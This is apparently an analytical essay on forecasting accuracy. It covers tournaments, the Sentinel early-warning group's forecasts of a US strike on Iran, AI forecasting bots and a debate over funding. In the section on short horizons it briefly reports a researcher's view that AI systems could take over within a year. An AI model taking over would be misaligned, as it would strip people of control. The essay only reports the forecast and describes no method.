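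Both groups underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

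On average, individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than the trend rule. Both rules had an advantage, since many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

Changing the subject can apparently reduce forecasting accuracy as much as lengthening the horizon. Superforecasters earned that status mostly by forecasting geopolitics, and their accuracy did not carry over to AI even at horizons of three years or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks at first.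 By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This result is compatible with short-range skill helping on long-range questions, because the institute compared accuracy with the size of the estimates, and nobody will know how accurate the estimates were until 2100. Suppose the true risk is 5%, half of the worst short-range forecasters say 1% and half say 9%, and the best all say 5%. Accuracy then has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the best short-range forecasters are also the best long-range ones. With only 38 questions, the accuracy scores are also noisy, which tends to push any correlation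 towards zero.

The result still matters for Zhang's hope that good forecasters' estimates of existential risk would persuade students and policymakers. If the people with the best records don't lean towards high or low estimates, their records give a sceptic little reason to prefer one estimate to another. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then run a fairer test of whether short-range accuracy carries over to longer horizons, by comparing accuracy at three years with accuracy at up to eight.

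A survey about AI in 2025 has the same limitation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people, who predicted how AI would develop over the year and when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. On the benchmark questions, people who expected such machines by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and people who expected them later had 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 39% of the time. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, so a year of benchmark scores was unlikely to show which group was right about when such machines will arrive. The respondents also had fairly similar views, since 90% expected such machines by 2040.

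The survey is more informative about general habits. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For one coding benchmark, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for AI companies' revenue only 58% did. Each figure comes from a single question, so one surprise could make everyone wrong at once. Even so, the results suggest that people can be well calibrated about one thing and overconfident about another at the same horizon.

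### When the long range becomes short

If short-range skill did not carry over to long horizons, Zhang's hypothesis about talent would fail, and so would much of the case for using tournaments to find long-range forecasters. The early-warning argument would still hold, because it depends only on short-range questions.

For AI, the distinction between short-range and long-range forecasting may soon stop mattering. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By that they mean roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Others also expect rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026)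 reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain sceptical.

If these forecasts are even roughly right, the most important questions about AI already fall within Zhang's short range, and the case for working on them doesn't depend on short-range accuracy carrying over to long horizons. But the tournament's forecasters have a poor record on these questions. In 2022 its superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and its experts gave 9%.

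People who follow AI closely have done better on some short-range questions. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the same people expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to be $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion.

Full-time forecasters have also been surprised. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was speeding up software research less than the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model gave a probability below 4% that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. In November, the group estimated from METR's report that the speed-up had reached 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario.

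## Early-warning forecasting in practice

Nobody has built Zhang's center, but Sentinel, a small group started in 2024, has been trying a much cheaper version. When its founders, forecaster Nuño Sempere and engineer Rai Sur, asked for donations that year, they pointed readers to Zhang's post. They also chose Zhang's optional variant, in which forecasters work alongside a crisis response unit. Its foresight team watches for events that could lead to a global catastrophe. If the danger looks high enough, Sentinel plans to alert its emergency response team first and then the public, and to keep forecasting while the responders work.

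### Four forecasters and two million news items

In August 2024 Sentinel had four forecasters and about ten reservists for emergencies. The forecasters all belonged to Samotsvety, a team that had won a forecasting competition by a huge margin. Sentinel had raised $95,000 and was asking for between $346,000 and $852,000 a year. The largest budget would have paid for seven forecasters and 30 reservists, while Zhang imagined a staff of 50 to 1,000. At the $200,000 per employee assumed earlier, his smallest center would cost more than ten times that budget.

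Sentinel's team can be small because software does most of the reading. It collects about two million news items a week, and language models pick out the ones that might matter. The forecasters discuss what is left and put probabilities on the most worrying developments. Sentinel publishes the results in a weekly newsletter. In Zhang's design, whole teams of people would have collected and filtered the news.

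If four people each read one item a minute for 40 hours a week, they would read 9,600 items, about 0.5% of the total. The models therefore have to discard at least 99.5% of the news before anyone sees it. Many of those items are presumably copies of the same story, so less is lost than this figure suggests. Still, if the models discard an early sign of a new disease, even good forecasters won't see it.

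### The forecast of a strike on Iran

Zhang wanted to keep forecasts private by default, but Sentinel publishes its forecasts, so outsiders can check them against events. On 23 February 2026, Sempere (2026) reported the team's probabilities that the United States would strike Iran by various dates. The forecasters had noticed that the US had about three times as many military aircraft in place as it had for the June 2025 strikes. A US official had said that full forces would be ready by mid-March.

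Five days later, on 28 February, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top military leaders, according to RANE's *The Weekly Rundown* (2026). Sentinel's questions therefore all resolved as "yes", and its forecasts had Brier scores of 0.38 for 8 March, 0.12 for the end of March and 0.04 for the end of June. The first is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50%. The forecasters were right that war was likely but expected it somewhat later, so they did worst on the nearest date, which mattered most to anyone deciding whether to leave Tehran that week.

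On 2 March Sempere wrote that the 66% had been well above Polymarket's figure of 20.5%. That comparison looks mistaken. As early as 18 February, MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets* put the market's figure for a strike by 31 March at 60%. Persian Popoff's *Seven Escalation Tracks Converging* (2026), from an anonymous website, lists the market's prices for several dates on the day before Sentinel's forecast:

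| US strike on Iran by | Sentinel, 23 February | Polymarket, 22 February |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | – | 20% |
| 8 March | 38% | – |
| 15 March | – | 46% |
| 31 March | 66% | 57% |
| 30 June | 79% | – |

Sempere seems to have compared Sentinel's forecast for the end of March with the market's price for the end of February. For the same date, Sentinel's forecast was about nine points higher than the market's, a modest advantage on a single question. Others had given warnings too. On 1 February, Ma (2026) reported one expert's estimate of 75% in *Top energy expert says probability the U.S. will attack Iran soon*.

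Sentinel did better on a harder question. In early February, its forecasters gave a 31% chance that Khamenei would cease to be supreme leader before April. Polymarket gave 19.5% at the time, according to Sempere. Those forecasts score 0.48 and 0.65. Both scores are poor because both had given low odds to an event that happened, but Sentinel's is clearly better.

None of this amounted to an alarm. Sempere marks each newsletter's title with a coloured square, which was green on 23 February and turned yellow only after the strikes. That may have been the right call, since Sentinel exists to warn of global catastrophes and most wars do not become one. The square was green again in the summer, on Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026). But by April Sempere was relaying warnings that the war might cause a food crisis in which millions went hungry, so the wider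 danger was not negligible.

The newsletter of 23 February also contains a small error that would matter in an emergency. Its summary gives a 12% chance of an oil tanker reaching Cuba by the end of April, while the main text gives 6.5%. The 6.5% figure also appears, with the same range, as the answer to a question about Iranian cyberattacks, so somebody probably copied it by mistake. A center with dozens of staff could assign someone to check for such errors.

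Sentinel's record on one war is weak evidence of its general accuracy. The newsletters contain enough probabilities for a much better test, if someone scores them all and compares them with market prices for the same dates.

### From warning to response

The forecasting half of Sentinel's plan is easier to evaluate than the emergency response half, and people doubted it less. Early sceptics told the founders to focus on forecasting and leave the response to others. The founders agreed that the response team was unproven but wanted to test it. They argued that responders who work with forecasters can start sooner, and that the forecasters can tell them which skills to recruit as a particular risk grows. Depending on the emergency, the response team might contact officials, build websites or gather information on the ground.

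The main example was VaccinateCA, a volunteer group whose members phoned pharmacies to find out which ones had COVID-19 vaccine. Within days the volunteers had better information than the official system. This is good evidence that private citizens can outperform a government in a crisis, but not that they can give early warning of one, because people already knew about the pandemic by the time there was a vaccine to look for.

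In April 2022, a few weeks after Zhang's post, supporters of the ALERT proposal were also arguing for standing emergency response teams. One of them considered the idea complementary to Zhang's, but thought that acting often needs different people from forecasting, and that some of the skills might even be negatively correlated. Someone who enjoys weighing evidence to refine a probability may be slow to act. ALERT's supporters wanted to add readiness exercises, a network of useful contacts and a budget set aside in advance. The two jobs overlapped in Sentinel's early roster, where Sempere led the forecasters and was also on the response team.

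There seems to be no public record of a Sentinel warning that led anyone to act. This may be because nothing bad enough has happened. If an emergency that deserves a full response comes once a decade on average, the chance of going two years without one is about 80%. But the founders also meant to practise on smaller emergencies, which happen all the time, and even their smallest budget included three reports on real interventions and their results. No such report appears to be public. This gap is more worrying, because practising on small emergencies is the only low-stakes way to find out whether the response team works.

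### What AI forecasters change

AI has made the forecasting itself much cheaper. Metaculus runs regular tournaments that compare AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters, on a scale where zero means the two teams were equally accurate. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. By spring 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the lead at 1.25 points, and Wilson's summer results put it at 0.26 (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times out of ten. The questions change each season, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but accuracy is no longer a clear reason to hire professionals instead of using bots.

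In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters, based on two kinds of question. A program generates some of the questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and the institute considers these a better test of humanlike judgment. Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on the questions from forecasting sites.

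Good Judgment, which has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, objects that this is a poor test of what its clients need. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the questions from forecasting sites include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, while decision-makers tend to bring the company new situations with little data.

*The Copier Line* raises a more serious objection for early warning. Forecasters on the benchmark can see the market price for these questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a forecaster who copied it would have looked excellent. An early-warning center would have no price to copy, because there is no busy market on questions like whether three sick laboratory workers are the start of a pandemic. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish that the AI systems are good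 at such questions, though they may well be.

AI can already do much of the routine work in Zhang's design. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes over periods from six months to the end of the century. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model does its own online research every week and gives a probability with a short rationale. This resembles the work of Zhang's "cold teams", but at a much faster pace.

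At launch, the four models' median forecast was a 0.04% chance of an event within 12 months that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. For such a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 0.01% within 12 months and 6% by 2050. The 2050 forecasts ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

A probability as low as 0.01% is hard to act on. Years without a catastrophe would barely test it, and if it rose to 0.02% next week, somebody would have to decide whether the risk had doubled or an alarming article had skewed a model's estimate. The dashboard helps somewhat by including the models' forecasts of how their answers would change if AI improved faster than they expected. Under that condition, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. People can use conditional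 forecasts like this one to decide which developments to watch.

Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks using forecasts may now be harder than making them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single tournament question. But decision-makers rarely know what to do from a probability alone. They also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. He expects AI to help because it can easily answer follow-up questions.

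*Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* sets out three conditions for forecasts to improve important decisions: somebody has to write questions that matter to the decision, the forecasts have to be accurate enough, and the people in charge have to be willing to use them. AI has mostly helped with accuracy. It can also draft questions, but a person still has to recognise the right ones and find time for them. Zhang never found time for the questions he bought from Sage, and a busy health minister may not either.

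### The dispute over funding

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market site Manifold estimates that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting without making demonstrably better decisions as a result. Other causes have gotten hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria. He thinks forecasting persists because effective altruists find it fun and because correcting a market from 57% to 53% feels productive.

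The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, corrected his claim that it had received millions of dollars. Most of its income comes from clients, and he agreed to change the post. The centre's representative accepted much of the rest of the post, saying that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had wrongly gone to platforms and research, with very little going to applied work. The centre had advised leading AI companies and was helping a British minister's team with a central policy.

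The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute defended the research. He wrote that its forecasts had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards more capable models need, and that the institute had advised senior US national security officials. He said he could not share most of the details, but gave the example of a grant programme for better AI benchmarks, which the institute's 2022 tournament had partly inspired. He also conceded that the impact of forecasting had been far less than he had hoped.

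His reply shows that important people read forecasts, which has some value, but not that they made better decisions as a result. One reader suggested that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the companies' policies worse. The chief executive answered that the work was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. But both groups could be wrong, and outsiders can't check advice they aren't allowed to see. Zhang's center would have the same problem with donors if it kept its forecasts private, because they would have to trust it for years between emergencies.

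The critic's case is mostly about platforms and tournaments. It does little to weaken the case for early warning, because early warning received hardly any of the money. The $95,000 that Sentinel had raised by the summer of 2024 is about 0.1% of his total. He also argues that if forecasting were useful, funders would pay teams directly to answer important questions instead of building more websites, which is close to what Zhang proposed.

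His demand for results is harder to dismiss. A funder can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether an alarm works, but can ask who received each smaller warning, what they did differently, and whether it helped. An employee of Founders Pledge, which also funds forecasting, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one, and thought further gains in precision were probably not worth buying. He saw more value in the habits that forecasting forces on an organisation, such as asking clear questions and airing disagreements. For an early-warning center, that suggests spending additional money on rehearsing the response before buying slightly better probabilities.

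The money may be harder to find now that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has closed its Forecasting Fund, which gave out $15.9 million in 2025. One commenter welcomed the change because they expected forecasting projects to be held to the same standards as other grants. Even the critic doubted that the funder's forecasting grants would fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027, an amount several times Sentinel's largest request.
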